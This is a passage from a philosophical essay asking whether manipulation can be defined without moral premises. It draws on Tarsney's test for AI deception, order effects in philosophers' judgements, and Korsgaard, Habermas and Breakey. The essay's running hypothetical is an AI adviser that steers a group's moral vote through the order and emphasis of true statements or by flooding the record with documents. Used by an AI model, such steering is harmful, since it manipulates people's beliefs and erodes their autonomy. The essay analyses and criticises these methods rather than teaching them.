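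The conditions are only semi-ideal because they are less demanding than the ones philosophers usually set. The person doesn't have to believe the records she sees, reason well about them or have unlimited time. Tarsney keeps the demands low so that researchers could put real people in roughly these conditions, observe what they conclude, and compare those conclusions with what people believe before and after hearing from an AI system. Doing this for a single model would take thousands of hours of human work, so he hopes to train other AI systems to do much of the checking.

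Suppose Maria has a credence of 0.5 that most hens in crowded sheds are in pain. (A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1.) Under semi-ideal conditions it would be 0.7, so she starts 0.2 away. An adviser then makes a statement that changes her credence:

| Maria's new credence | Distance from 0.7 | Deceptive? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.30 | Yes |
| 0.65 | 0.05 | No |
| 0.95 | 0.25 | Yes |

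On this measure, the adviser can leave Maria's credence anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9 without deceiving her. An adviser that raises it to 0.95 has misled her by overselling something she would have come to believe anyway. For the general case, Tarsney suggests a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Measured from Maria's semi-ideal credence, this divergence penalizes overconfidence more and lowers the upper limit to about 0.86. Choices have no such scale, so he compares the option she chooses after the statement with the one she would have chosen without it. The statement is manipulative if it tends to lead her to an option she would rank lower from a semi-ideal vantage point.

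Tarsney calls his standard subjective because it depends on what the addressee would endorse. An objective standard would depend on what is true or what is good for her. Such a standard would permit an AI system to hide evidence of a vaccine's side effects from people who would overreact to it, or to exaggerate the health benefits of exercise to people too short-sighted to exercise otherwise. Someone would also have to decide what is rational and good, and in practice that would be the developers or regulators. His definitions don't mention the system's beliefs or intentions, because a system that can persuade voters to support an authoritarian is dangerous "regardless of what's going on inside its head".

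I find this persuasive as a way to protect people from machines. It gives sensible results in several cases that were awkward for other accounts. Ms. Jackson's doctor manipulated her, because on learning both the death rate and the survival rate she would have wanted the treatment. The sincere fanatic's good faith doesn't excuse him, since only the effect on his audience matters. But the test also permits some strange methods, since an adviser that hypnotised Maria into a credence of exactly 0.7 would not count as deceiving her.

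### What changes when the endorsement makes acts right

Tarsney took his inspiration from metaethics, where "ideal advisor" theories say that what a person ought to do is whatever an idealised version of her would advise. So it is natural for a constructivist to borrow the idea back, and to say that an act is wrong if and only if people would agree that it is under semi-ideal conditions, and that there is nothing more to its being wrong. Neither condition mentions manipulation, so this version avoids the most obvious circle. It also has real content, because people with all the information and plenty of time can still reason badly. (The word "relevant" is as suspicious here as it was in Wright's list.)

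But on this view, leading people away from what they would endorse is the same as leading them away from what is right. A realist can say that an adviser manipulated people into a true belief, or that an honest adviser led them into a false one. A constructivist who borrows Tarsney's definition can't say either about a moral belief. They would have to say that a hypnotist who gets people to agree with the right verdict hasn't manipulated them, and that a patient teacher whose lessons tend to confuse people has manipulated them.

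A worse problem is that, under this definition, nothing that happens during semi-ideal reflection can count as manipulation. Suppose the adviser shows the hundred people all the available information over several weeks, beginning with the herders. They are then in semi-ideal conditions, so whatever they endorse at the end is the standard, and nothing the adviser did can have moved them away from it. The same is true if the adviser begins with the slaughterhouse. This isn't a criticism of Tarsney, who designed his definition to assess statements made outside such reflection, by comparing their effects with its results.

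The adviser can also change what information is available. Suppose the public record on farming consists of 1,000 documents, 400 about herding families and 600 about crowded sheds, and the adviser publishes 9,000 more about herding families, all of them accurate. People who read everything would now spend 94% of their time on the herders. Tarsney warns that AI systems can produce enormous volumes of reviews, news articles and essays, and can pose as large numbers of people on social media. For him, the added documents would make the semi-ideal result a poorer guide, but for the constructivist they would change what is right, so the adviser could make meat-eating permissible by writing enough about herders.

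We could freeze the record at a date before AI advisers existed, but then later discoveries about hens wouldn't count. Or we could delete only the documents that manipulate people. To identify them we would have to know what people would endorse after reading the record, and that depends on which documents we have deleted.

Finally, people have to receive the information in some order. Suppose that those who meet the herders first would end up with a credence of 0.8 that people may raise animals for food, while those who see the slaughterhouse first would end up at 0.3. An adviser moves someone from 0.5 to 0.65. This is an improvement if we measure against 0.8, because her distance from it shrinks from 0.3 to 0.15, but it is deceptive if we measure against 0.3, because that distance grows from 0.2 to 0.35. It is also deceptive if we measure against the average of the two endpoints, 0.55,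 but the average depends on which orders we include and how often, and perhaps nobody would end up there.

If people reach several endpoints on whether hens are in pain, that just means the measurement is imprecise, and we can look for a better one. A constructivist who identifies moral truth with the endpoint has nothing else to measure, and can't simply require a fair order either. *Are moral reasons response-dependent?* (Jaffro, 2015) gives a useful parallel. A theory on which being funny depends on people's responses can't make a sense of the comic a condition for responding properly, because the theory was supposed to explain that sense.

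Perhaps a rational person's conclusions wouldn't depend on the order. This is true of someone who updates her beliefs by Bayes's theorem. If one piece of evidence triples the odds of a claim and another halves them, odds of 1 to 1 become 3 to 2 whichever she hears first. But she needs to know how strongly each piece of evidence supports the claim. That makes sense for a claim about hens' pain. If the claim is instead that people may raise animals for food, and its truth consists in what people would conclude, the strength of the evidence is exactly what the two groups disagree about.

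### Order effects among philosophers

These difficulties would matter less if careful people reached the same moral conclusions whatever order they considered the cases in. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested this in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), comparing professional philosophers with two other groups on familiar dilemmas. In Switch, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless you divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In Push, you can save the five only by pushing a heavy man into the boxcar's path.

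In Schwitzgebel (2011), *The Instability of Philosophers' Judgments about Hypothetical Moral Scenarios*, 54% of philosophers rated Switch and Push as morally equivalent when they saw Switch first, and 73% did when they saw Push first. Among those with a PhD who worked on ethics, the shares were 50% and 75%. People who see Push first tend to call it bad and then say much the same about Switch, while those who see Switch first tend to accept it but don't go on to accept Push.

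The order also seemed to affect philosophers' principles. The doctrine of the double effect says that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a side effect of pursuing it, which would explain why Push is worse than Switch. In Schwitzgebel's *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement...* (2012), philosophers were asked about the doctrine after they had all read the same cases. Of those who saw Switch first, 62% endorsed it, against 46% of those who saw Push first. The figures were 70% and 28% when the experimenters also arranged a second pair of cases to sway opinion the same way.

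Schwitzgebel and Cushman's *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* describes the second experiment, which gave expertise a better chance to make a difference. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated Switch and one other case, in random order, on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). The other case was Push for half of them and Drop for the rest. In Drop, you pull a lever to drop someone into the boxcar's path. The experimenters asked half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and different versions of each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering.

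On average, people gave Switch 3.2 when they saw it first and 4.2 when they saw it second. The shares who gave both cases the same rating also changed with the order:

| Group and cases | Switch first | Switch second |
|---|---|---|
| All participants, Push and Switch | 24% | 45% |
| All participants, Drop and Switch | 46% | 70% |
| Philosophy professors specialising in ethics, either pair | 26% | 56% |
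| Other philosophers, either pair | 42% | 52% |

The larger shift among ethics specialists may be due to chance. But the experimenters found no sign that expertise reduced the effect, and people who said they already had stable opinions on these issues were no less affected. Participants in the reflection condition took about twice as long to answer, but the order affected them just as much.

This experiment did not reproduce the effect on philosophers' principles. Among philosophers who saw Switch first, 59% supported the doctrine of the double effect, compared with 62% of the others. But only 66 philosophers were both unfamiliar with such research and in circumstances close to those of the original study, which is too few for a proper comparison. So there is much stronger evidence that order affects judgements about cases than that it affects the principles people later accept.

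No independent team seems to have repeated the order experiments with philosophers. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (Horvath and Wiegmann 2021), a related preregistered study, tested moral philosophers and laypeople for five other biases. Across all the scenarios, irrelevant features of the presentation affected both groups, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Philosophers clearly showed one well-known effect, answering a question about saving lives differently when it described the same outcomes in terms of deaths. But only laypeople showed a significant effect in a case where the question mentioned either five swimmers being saved or a fisherman being killed. Philosophers may therefore have an advantage in some cases, although Horvath and Wiegmann doubt that anyone could predict which ones without running experiments.

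These experiments lasted minutes, and a 15-second delay is much shorter than weeks of reflection. Schwitzgebel and Cushman are still inclined to think that order stops mattering much at some level of expertise, though they haven't found that level. I wouldn't conclude that semi-ideal reflection always has several endpoints, but a constructivist who assumes it has only one has some contrary evidence to explain.

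Order effects needn't be mistakes. *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* mentions several explanations, including that people may be updating their beliefs on new evidence when they see the second case. Horne and Livengood (2017), in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, argue that if sensitivity to order made judgements unreliable, we would also have to distrust deliberation, testimony, memory and perception. This may well defend philosophers against the charge that their judgements are unreliable. It helps a constructivist less, because if people can respond sensibly at every step and still reach different conclusions, there is no error that would justify rejecting either conclusion.

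### Brandt's list of excluded influences

We could try to narrow the range of endpoints by describing good reflection in more detail. The philosopher Richard Brandt did this in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), without using moral terms. On his view, a desire is rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moments. Only the facts and logic may change her desires, so Brandt excludes the influence of other people's prestige, evaluative language, external rewards and punishments, and artificially induced states of feeling. He calls what remains "value-free reflection".

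An auditor could check most of this list without having an opinion about animals. The list rules out nagging, hypnosis, and an adviser using its reputation for wisdom to persuade. It also applies to emphasis, because neither history A nor history B made every relevant fact as vivid as possible. If people go over all the facts often enough, which they heard first may stop mattering.

However, vividness can change a desire without showing that anything was wrong with it. A vivid film of open-heart surgery might put people off heart surgery, although they already knew that it involves cutting people open. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* objects more generally that Brandt confuses conditioning with deliberation. His therapy works largely by weakening associations that people picked up in childhood, so it separates psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, which isn't the same as separating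 rational desires from irrational ones. A constructivist could reply that healthy desires are good enough. But if a week of vivid slaughterhouse films removes someone's taste for bacon, we still have to ask whether she has learned something or just acquired an aversion.

The exclusions are debatable too. Without evaluative language, the hundred people could not call the sheds cruel or the herders' way of life valuable, though people often come to understand a moral question by using such words. Prestige can mislead, but listening to someone who has been right before can also be sensible. Brandt's list would be easier to accept if we knew why these influences should not count.

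### Why leave anything out?

David Enoch asked this in *Why Idealize?* (2005), and the question applies to every theory that counts only responses under improved conditions. Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) sets out Enoch's argument before replying to it. We put a new battery in a watch because we want it to show the right time, and the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery would be no reason to distrust it, because whatever it showed would be correct.

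Realists can distrust manipulated opinions as unreliable guides to independent facts about value, but constructivists can't give this reason. They might instead argue that excluding some responses leads to more plausible verdicts. Enoch replies that many possible theories would do that equally well, so a theory needs further support. Constructivists might also appeal to ordinary practice, since we trust people's wishes more when they are well informed. Enoch thinks we do this because we assume, rightly or wrongly, that there are independent facts about value which informed people detect more reliably.

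He allows one exception, for a philosopher who openly revises our ordinary view of value and so can keep the practice while giving up the assumption behind it. This seems to me to give constructivists an opening, because they could say they are keeping our practice of discounting manipulated opinions. But the practice covers clear cases such as lies and drugs much better than it covers the order in which things are presented, and people who have grown used to persuasive advisers may have a different practice.

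*Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) offers another reason. If something is wrong for you whenever you disapprove of it, you can't be mistaken, so there is no moral progress to make and no point in reflecting. That is a good reason to want some gap between what people think and what is right, but it doesn't favor any particular gap. A theory that counted only the opinions people would have when drunk would also allow sober people to be mistaken.

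Sobel's own answer, which concerns theories of what is good for a person, is that we should count informed desires because they are for the option as it really is. For example, a woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible, in a sense doesn't want the marriage she would actually get. Giving her accurate information doesn't presuppose an independent fact about what is good for her.

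He compares this with testing which ice cream flavour someone likes best. Testers might have her clean her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and change the order in case a lingering taste of toothpaste spoils the first one. They can choose these precautions without knowing which flavour she will prefer, because the aim is to give her an accurate impression of each. I think this answers Enoch on false information, because it gives constructivists a reason to reject history C without appealing to an independent truth about the ethics of farming. Sobel also wants people to have an accurate emotional impression as well as the facts, so a similar reason could require the hundred people to see both the sheds and the small farms.

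The ice-cream test's implications for histories A and B are less clear. Testers vary the order because toothpaste hides how ice cream tastes, and we know how ice cream tastes with a clean palate. If a week with the herders makes the sheds seem less terrible, it may have hidden what the sheds are like or put them in perspective. To tell which, we would need to know how terrible the sheds ought to seem.

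One experience may also permanently change how a person has the next. Sobel repeats a point from his earlier article on full information, that it is hard to see how anyone could know what all her possible first kisses would be like, because after the first few she can't experience another as her first. Similarly, someone who has spent a week in the slaughterhouse can't then meet the herders as someone who hasn't.

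Enoch later replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Even if Sobel is right, his reason for idealising covers only influences that give people a wrong impression of the options, so a constructivist who wants to exclude other influences needs another reason.

### Would she have resisted?

According to Quante (2012), in *Assessing "non-alienation" in John Christman's conception of personal autonomy*, Christman's theory builds on those of Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin, which appeal to people's higher-order attitudes, by adding a historical component. On Frankfurt's and Dworkin's theories, roughly, a desire is your own if you approve of having it. A manipulator can get round this by giving you the approval along with the desire. Christman's theory considers how you acquired the desire as well as what you think of it now.

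On Christman's conditions, which Mele (2020) quotes in *History and Personal Autonomy*, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development when she was attending to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it. Her lack of resistance must not be due to factors that inhibit self-reflection, and her reflection must be at least minimally rational.

This test handles many cases well. If the waitress had noticed that the pickup artist was conditioning her, she would presumably have resisted, and so would people who learned that a drug in the water supply was changing their minds about factory farming. The test also gives each of the hundred people a say over the adviser's methods. If someone would have objected had she noticed that her sympathy for the herders was growing because she had met them first, her new attitude fails the test.

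But people also resist influences that improve them. Suppose Karl, a committed segregationist, slowly loses his prejudice through working beside a Black colleague. If he had noticed the change, he would have asked for a transfer. Karl is now glad of it, yet his new attitude fails the test, while the prejudice he absorbed without resistance as a boy may pass. This is odd but perhaps tolerable for a theory of autonomy. A constructivist who used the test to decide which opinions count would have to discount Karl's new opinion of segregation because he would have resisted becoming less racist.

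The more familiar difficulty is a regress. Suppose the adviser spends the first week persuading a farmer that it is good to let an expert shape one's feelings. In the second week it makes her fonder of the herders, and she notices but doesn't resist. She doesn't resist because of the attitude she acquired in the first week, so we should ask whether she would have resisted that earlier change. Perhaps she wouldn't have, because she already trusted the adviser after months of good advice about crop prices. Then we have to ask how she came to trust it, and what made her willing to trust anyone on such grounds.

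The questions can't go on forever, because we eventually reach a small child with no views from which to resist anything. If we stop earlier, at an attitude we haven't tested, a manipulator could have produced it. If every attitude has to pass the test, nobody has any autonomous desires.

Christman's condition about self-reflection is supposed to prevent this. If it excludes only things like drugs, exhaustion and hypnosis, an auditor can apply it, but the adviser's influence easily passes. The farmer reflects a great deal, but by standards the adviser gave her. If the condition also excludes whatever makes her reflect by the wrong standards, we need to know which standards are right. This is the problem of two standards that approve themselves, now within one person. Gerald Dworkin had already required that the process by which a person identifies with her desires not be alien to her, and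 Vice argues in *Personal Autonomy* (1999) that some cases satisfy Dworkin's conditions and still go wrong.

### Changes of value that people would want

Karl's case suggests that a good test has to let people's values change. Someone who takes up classical music because she hopes to learn to love it wants to acquire a new value. She can't say exactly what she will find in the music, and an adviser that served only her present tastes would get in her way. So a ban on changing people's values would be a mistake, and we need to know which changes are legitimate.

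One proposal is that a change is legitimate if people direct it themselves and can still notice what their values leave out. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes how numbers can undermine this ability. A student may go to university out of curiosity, start to watch her grade average, and gradually stop noticing anything grades don't measure. She had plenty of information and time, never resisted the change, and would probably endorse it now, so she may pass both Tarsney's test and Christman's. But she seems to have lost something, and she is in a poor position to see what it is.

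We could look for this kind of narrowing without deciding whether meat-eating is wrong. A month after the group in history A votes, we could show them the slaughterhouse again and see whether it can still affect them. If nothing can, we have some reason for suspicion. But a firm moral conviction also makes people hard to move. If no description of a plantation owner's difficulties could weaken someone's opposition to slavery, we wouldn't think worse of that opposition, and we might worry if one did. To use openness to change as an entry condition, we would have to say which changes people should remain open to.

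In his 2021 essay *On the Limits of Idealized Values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers the view that a person should value whatever an idealised version of her would value. There are many procedures for idealising her, and they may produce versions who want different things. She could ask these versions which procedure to trust, but each might recommend the procedure that produced it. Carlsmith suggests that she can still learn from them as advisers, but at some point she has to choose what to value without an idealised self to make the choice correct.

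This seems bearable for one person deciding how to live. It is harder for the hundred people, because on the constructivist view their choice between procedures could decide whether anyone may raise animals for food. They would have to choose before their weeks of reflection began, with the values their parents, teachers and advertisers had already given them, and quite possibly on the adviser's recommendation.

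## Can the standard be derived from what rational agency or honest argument requires?

Kantians hold that one rule about reflection, the ban on manipulation, does not depend on which procedure anyone chooses. If someone steals your ballot paper and fills it in, you haven't voted, whatever the election rules are. Likewise, someone who gets a verdict out of people by tricks or force hasn't got their agreement. On this view, the ban is a precondition of agreement rather than a result of it, so nobody can remove it by persuading people to vote against it.

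In the ordinary sense of "agree", most of a country can agree on something because somebody manipulated them. Kantians use the word in a stricter sense. They have to show that this stricter sense follows from what agreeing involves, and not from an added moral rule, such as that people deserve equal respect. To help the hundred people, it also has to distinguish history A from history B.

### The promise that nobody can accept

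Kant said that someone who borrows money on a false promise treats the lender as a mere means, because the lender "cannot possibly assent" to it. He did not explain why, but Korsgaard did in *The Right to Lie* (1986). If the lender believes the promise, she assents to a loan, which is not what the borrower is offering. If she sees through it but wants him to have the money anyway, she can tell him to forget the promise and take the cash, which makes it a handout. Or she can hand it over without comment and only pretend to accept his promise. Either way, because she knows what he is doing, she is not lending on the strength of his promise.

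Korsgaard infers that people can assent only if they know what is going on and have some power over it. An act fails her test if its nature and success depend on the other person's ignorance or powerlessness, whether or not that person would mind. For example, someone who steals a present you were about to give him has still stolen it, even if you aren't upset.

A constructivist can get a good deal from this. An auditor could apply the test without having an opinion about animals, and people who pass it can still reason badly, so it meets Wright's conditions of independence and substantiality. It also gives deception and coercion a common explanation, whereas defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure merely joined them with an "or". (Nagging is a harder case, since someone who gives in usually knew what was happening and could have refused.)

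The test also gives us a reason to object to the hypnotist who moves Maria's credence to exactly where it would have been under semi-ideal conditions. In *What's Wrong With Lying?*, Korsgaard imagines stealing your voter registration card, voting in your place, and then telling you that she voted for the candidate you would have chosen anyway. That might make you less angry, but you still didn't get to vote. Tarsney's definition doesn't capture this difference because it compares only outcomes.

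For the same reason, we can't conclude that people were manipulated just because we dislike their decision. Korsgaard calls it cheating to treat a choice you disagree with as evidence that the person was unfit to make it. Sarah Skwire makes a similar complaint about the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. She thinks they call some marketing manipulative mainly because poorer people respond to it with choices the economists find irrational.

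However, you can be unable to assent to what someone does to you and still form a judgement of your own. Suppose a friend gets you to a lecture by falsely promising free food, and the lecture convinces you that pigs are intelligent. You couldn't have assented to the trick, but your new opinion is as good as anyone else's in the audience. Korsgaard could reply that the trick must affect the verdict itself. She quotes Kant's remark that the verdict of reason "is always simply the agreement of free citizens", each of whom may object or even veto. If the verdict on animals has to be an agreement of that kind, then people the adviser deceived about pigs have not really agreed, so history C fails.

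### Placing a certain emphasis

Korsgaard goes beyond lies and mentions the everyday temptation to tidy up an anecdote, or just "to place a certain emphasis", to make sure we get the reaction we want. The adviser does this in histories A and B.

Suppose the adviser announces its method. If the effect of the order then disappears, the method fails Korsgaard's test, and if people are still swayed, it passes. The test therefore favors influences that people can't resist even when they know about them, which is an awkward result. A constructivist could reply that these influences fail too, because people have no power over an influence they can't resist. But the adviser has to present its material in some order, so if every order sways people this way, every presentation fails, including a random one. Either way, histories A and B get the same verdict.

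Korsgaard also attributes to Kant the rule that persuasion is wrong if it aims to distract listeners from the reasons they ought to use, or from the reasons the speaker thinks they will use. To apply the first part, we would need to know how much hens matter. The second part depends only on the speaker's expectations. It rules out holding back the slaughterhouse to stop people from deciding on the basis of the hens' suffering, and equally rules out holding back the herders. But if two advisers happen to choose these orders without expecting listeners to use any particular reasons, the rule permits both, and their groups still reach opposite verdicts.

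In a footnote, Korsgaard raises a difficulty that she thinks Kant neglected. An argument has to be presented somehow, and someone who admires you can't listen to you as if she didn't. Korsgaard reads Plato as asking whether a teacher may use his attractiveness to draw a student's attention to good reasons, as opposed to distracting the student from bad ones. The question seems sensible for a geometry teacher, because we can check whether the student now understands the proof, but a constructivist has no such check on the adviser in history A.

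Kant's requirement that we act only on principles everyone could follow does no better. On Korsgaard's reading, a method of getting what you want is wrong if it would stop working once everyone used it. Lying usually fails this test, because people would stop believing one another. But choosing the order of true statements for effect might still work if every adviser did it, since people always have to hear something first.

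### Surprise parties and fundamental principles

The philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil objects that if we may never do anything that depends on force or deception, we may not defend ourselves, enforce laws or punish criminals. The same worry applies to surprise parties. Kahn (2014), in *Defending the possible consent interpretation from actual attacks*, answers her on behalf of Korsgaard and Onora O'Neill, the test's other main defender. Korsgaard accepts that the test, as an ideal, rules out all these things, but she adds special principles for dealing with evil, which allow you to lie to a murderer who comes looking for your friend.

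O'Neill's *Between consenting adults* (1990) treats not using people as only part of treating them as persons. She applies the test more narrowly, only to the fundamental principle on which someone acts. A friend who hides your birthday cake is deceiving you, but deception is not her basic aim.

In passages that Kahn quotes, O'Neill adds that consent is genuine only if people could have refused, and that someone who presses on after a refusal takes away that possibility. What makes refusal possible depends on the circumstances. Someone who hands over a wallet at gunpoint has hardly consented. Some deals between prostitutes and their clients look like agreements between adults but may not be free either, because of pimps and social ostracism.

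O'Neill's attention to background conditions is useful because we could find out whether the hundred people can switch the adviser off, ask for the material in another order or consult someone else, and whether anyone makes trouble for those who do. But the conditions *C* in a constructivist's schema have to be definite, and O'Neill doesn't think any single list of requirements guarantees genuine consent everywhere.

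Looking to fundamental principles helps less, because whether a verdict is valid would again depend on someone's private intentions. Beginning with the herders would be innocent if the developers' basic aim was to help people understand farming, but not if it was to get them to agree.

### Agency turned to another's ends

When Jones won votes by quoting Scripture, he needed the voters to think for themselves. On Massimo Renzo's view, relying on their thinking was part of the wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as writing that in manipulation our practical agency is "coopted by the manipulator and turned against itself". Kant forbade people to use one another's humanity as a mere means, and by humanity he meant the capacity to choose ends by reason. Renzo thinks manipulators use this capacity for their own ends.

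Renzo applies the argument to well-meant manipulation too. When Irving manipulates Tonya into sticking to her decision to leave an abusive partner, he seems to serve her ends, not his own. Renzo replies that Irving has made her success his own end, and imposes it on her by not leaving her free to choose whether and how to pursue her goal. Similarly, an adviser that wanted only what the hundred people wanted could still be using them.

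But a physics teacher also relies on her students' reasoning to bring about a result she has chosen, and so does anyone who wins an argument honestly. According to Renzo, manipulators differ because they make people respond less well to their reasons. Without that condition, the argument implies that the physics teacher acts wrongly. But a thoroughgoing constructivist who includes it faces the familiar circle and can't use the argument to separate A from B.

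### Where the respect comes from

In *What's Wrong With Lying?*, Korsgaard says that the Kantian objection to lying for someone's own good appeals to a "pure moral claim" that people have a right to run their own lives because the lives are theirs, whether or not they run them well. In *Evaluating Manipulation*, Sunstein (2025) also puts the Kantian case in moral terms, saying that manipulation deprives people of agency, insults their dignity and fails to respect their autonomy. If the argument starts from moral claims like these, it belongs to restricted constructivism.

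Korsgaard has tried to derive this respect from something more basic. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains her argument, things get their value from people's reflective choices. When you treat your ends as worth pursuing, you treat your own capacity to choose as valuable. Other people have the same capacity, so you are incoherent if you don't value it in them too. A Mafioso who is loyal to his family and ruthless to everyone else can't justify his conduct by universal principles, and Korsgaard thinks he fails as a rational agent.

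Some critics reply that the argument works only if humanity already has value, which would be a realist premise. Others point out that a condition of something's value need not be valuable itself. For example, people need light to admire a painting's beauty, but that doesn't make the light beautiful. The step from your own humanity to other people's is also doubtful. You need your own capacity to choose in order to pursue your ends, but you can often pursue them very well while ignoring someone else's.

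A different argument in *What's Wrong With Lying?* may suit constructivists better. Korsgaard says there are no independent tests for views about what makes a life good, so your view has only the authority of your own reason, and you must grant the same authority to everyone else's reason. Constructivists already hold that moral views have no independent test, so they could extend this argument to morality without assuming that humanity is valuable. But it shows at most that nobody's reason counts for more than anyone else's, and a sceptic could accept that and conclude that nobody's counts for anything. The adviser's owner in history A can also accept that the hundred people have equal votes, as long as 90 of them vote yes.

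### Why be an agent?

Korsgaard replies to her critics that some standards belong to the nature of a thing. A house is supposed to be a habitable shelter, so a house that shelters nobody is defective as a house, whatever the builder wanted. Similarly, people make themselves into agents by governing themselves according to principles, and she thinks these principles must include Kant's moral law. Asking why one should follow them is like asking why a house should keep the rain out.

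David Enoch replied in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006) that even if Korsgaard is right about what agency requires, someone could say that he doesn't care about being an agent. He would be content to be a "shmagent", who does much what agents do but lacks whatever aim is supposed to make them agents. Telling him that he falls short as an agent would then be no criticism, just as it is no criticism of an open-sided tractor shelter to say that it makes a poor house.

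Korsgaardians usually answer that we can't opt out of agency the way we can opt out of building houses. While we are awake we have to decide what to do, and even doing nothing can be a decision. Enoch responds that being stuck in a game does not give anyone a reason to win it. If kidnappers forced you to play chess, you might have no reason to try for checkmate.

Luca Ferrero extended the defence in 2009 by arguing that anyone who asks "Why should I be an agent?" is asking for a reason, and weighing reasons is part of what agents do. On his view, no one can ask this question from outside agency, although someone can ask why they should play chess without playing it. Enoch later replied that it doesn't matter whether a sceptic can coherently ask the question, because anyone who thinks all reasons come from agency still has to explain why agency's standards have authority.

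Ferrero seems right that nobody can ask for reasons without exercising some kind of agency. But this kind consists only in having ends, weighing considerations and acting on them, and Iago does all of that very competently. If agency also requires respect for other people's reason, it excludes Iago's methods, but Iago evidently lacks that kind of agency, so people can avoid it. Korsgaard needs a single kind of agency that is both unavoidable and incompatible with manipulation.

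A counterpart to Enoch's question arises even if, as constructivists might say, they don't need to convince Iago and only want to know which agreements count. Let "shmagreement" be just like agreement in Korsgaard's sense, except that advisers may choose order and emphasis for effect. Why should agreement make an act right when shmagreement does not? Replying that shmagreement isn't really agreement doesn't answer the question, because people who reflected under the permissive standard *S*<sub>1</sub> will think that shmagreement has everything worth having.

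### What arguers take for granted

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas looked for the standard in conversation rather than in the individual agent. In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), he distinguished two ways of dealing with other people. Someone acts communicatively if she tries to reach an understanding with others, who are free to accept or reject what she says, and strategically if she tries to get a result out of them. Strategic action can be open, as in haggling, or hidden, as when a speaker pretends to be seeking an understanding. Habermas classed manipulation as the hidden kind. He thought strategic uses of language were parasitic on honest talk, in the way that a con man succeeds only because his listeners think he is sincerely trying to tell them something.

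In a 1983 essay on discourse ethics, Habermas argued that anyone who argues in earnest presupposes certain rules. His list, which he took from the legal theorist Robert Alexy, includes these:

- Anyone who can speak and act may take part.
- Anyone may question any assertion, introduce any assertion, and express their attitudes, desires and needs.
- No coercion, internal or external, may stop anyone from using these rights.

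He knew that real discussions fall short of this. But he held that people who argue while denying the rules contradict themselves, in a sense he took from the philosopher Karl-Otto Apel. What they say conflicts with what they do in saying it, as when someone says aloud that she is not speaking. "I finally convinced him by lying to him" sounds wrong for a related reason, and we would more naturally say "I talked him into it." Nor can a committee properly say that it convinced itself a policy was fair by silencing everyone who objected.

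Habermas derived from these rules, and from an idea of what it is to justify a norm, the principle that a norm is valid only if everyone affected could freely accept the foreseeable effects of everyone's following it. He later added that a factual claim may be false however well people have justified it, whereas a moral norm's rightness consists only in its being acceptable under ideal conditions of argument. He therefore needs entry conditions as much as Rawls does.

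Habermas's rules describe a procedure, but they count as a non-procedural standard in the sense constructivists need, because they apply whether or not people have approved them in a discussion. If the hundred people voted to let the adviser silence anyone who disagreed, the vote would not make the silencing legitimate.

It is less clear whether the rules are free of moral premises. The pragmatist Richard Rorty denied that argument has universal presuppositions of this kind. Someone who argues with three colleagues presupposes that those three may object, but not obviously that everyone affected may join in, since a cabinet can argue honestly in private. Extending the permission to object to everyone affected seems to require the further premise that everyone's objections deserve a hearing.

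A manipulator can also avoid the contradiction by never claiming, even to himself, to have convinced anybody. Habermas answered sceptics who refuse to argue by saying that nobody can permanently withdraw from communicative action without seriously harming themselves. This resembles the Korsgaardian reply about agency and faces a similar objection, since a man who talks honestly with his family can still deceive his customers.

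### Equal rights and unequal skill

In histories A and B, everyone may speak, the adviser answers every question, and nobody threatens anyone, so both discussions satisfy Habermas's rules. The rules cover who may speak, but not how a far more skilled speaker may select and arrange true statements.

The right to object helps against omissions. Suppose 1,000 true statements bear on the question, and each of the hundred people knows ten of them. If each person's ten are a random selection, there is about a 63% chance that somebody knows any given statement, so together they could supply much of what the adviser left out. If they all know the same ten, they could supply only those. Either way, the adviser can answer each objection with whichever of its own statements works best, and the right to object doesn't make people as good as the adviser at choosing effective statements.

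Habermas could say that the adviser exercises a kind of internal coercion. Habermas wanted participants to be moved only by the force of the better argument, and the order of presentation is a different force. But we would have to know which argument is better. If the better argument is whichever one prevails when people follow the rules, the argument for raising animals is better in history A and worse in history B. If it is the one whose considerations really weigh more, a constructivist can't yet say which argument that is.

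We could add a rule about which facts a speaker selects. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, imagines Anna arguing with Bob about abortion. Anna knows some true facts about fetal development that would probably make Bob wary of her pro-choice position. She thinks this reaction would be mistaken, so she keeps the facts from him and argues from other true premises for a view she sincerely holds. Breakey calls this rational manipulation, provided that Bob has no compelling reason to expect her to do it. Breakey says it fails a "sunlight test" because it wouldn't work with Bob's understanding and consent.

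This rule suits a constructivist unusually well because what Anna has to disclose depends on what she thinks Bob would find important, not on what is actually important. We can therefore apply the rule without knowing who is right about abortion. It would condemn an adviser that aimed to get people's agreement and didn't mention the slaughterhouse because it expected them to care about it.

But Breakey doesn't count foregrounding some evidence, or framing a case around the points one finds strongest, as rational manipulation. He says that people never have unlimited time, though this excuse is weaker in long discussions. The adviser in history A does get to the slaughterhouse, and Breakey would condemn the adviser only if it hid the subject as if in fine print. If it gave the slaughterhouse and the herders a full week each, it would have suppressed nothing, and the order in which it presented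 them might still decide the vote.

Breakey's condition about expectations also excuses any practice that has become usual. Salespeople may leave out the case against their product because everyone knows they do. If people came to expect the same of AI advisers, an adviser that never mentioned the slaughterhouse would no longer be rationally manipulating them.

### Can a machine be sincere?

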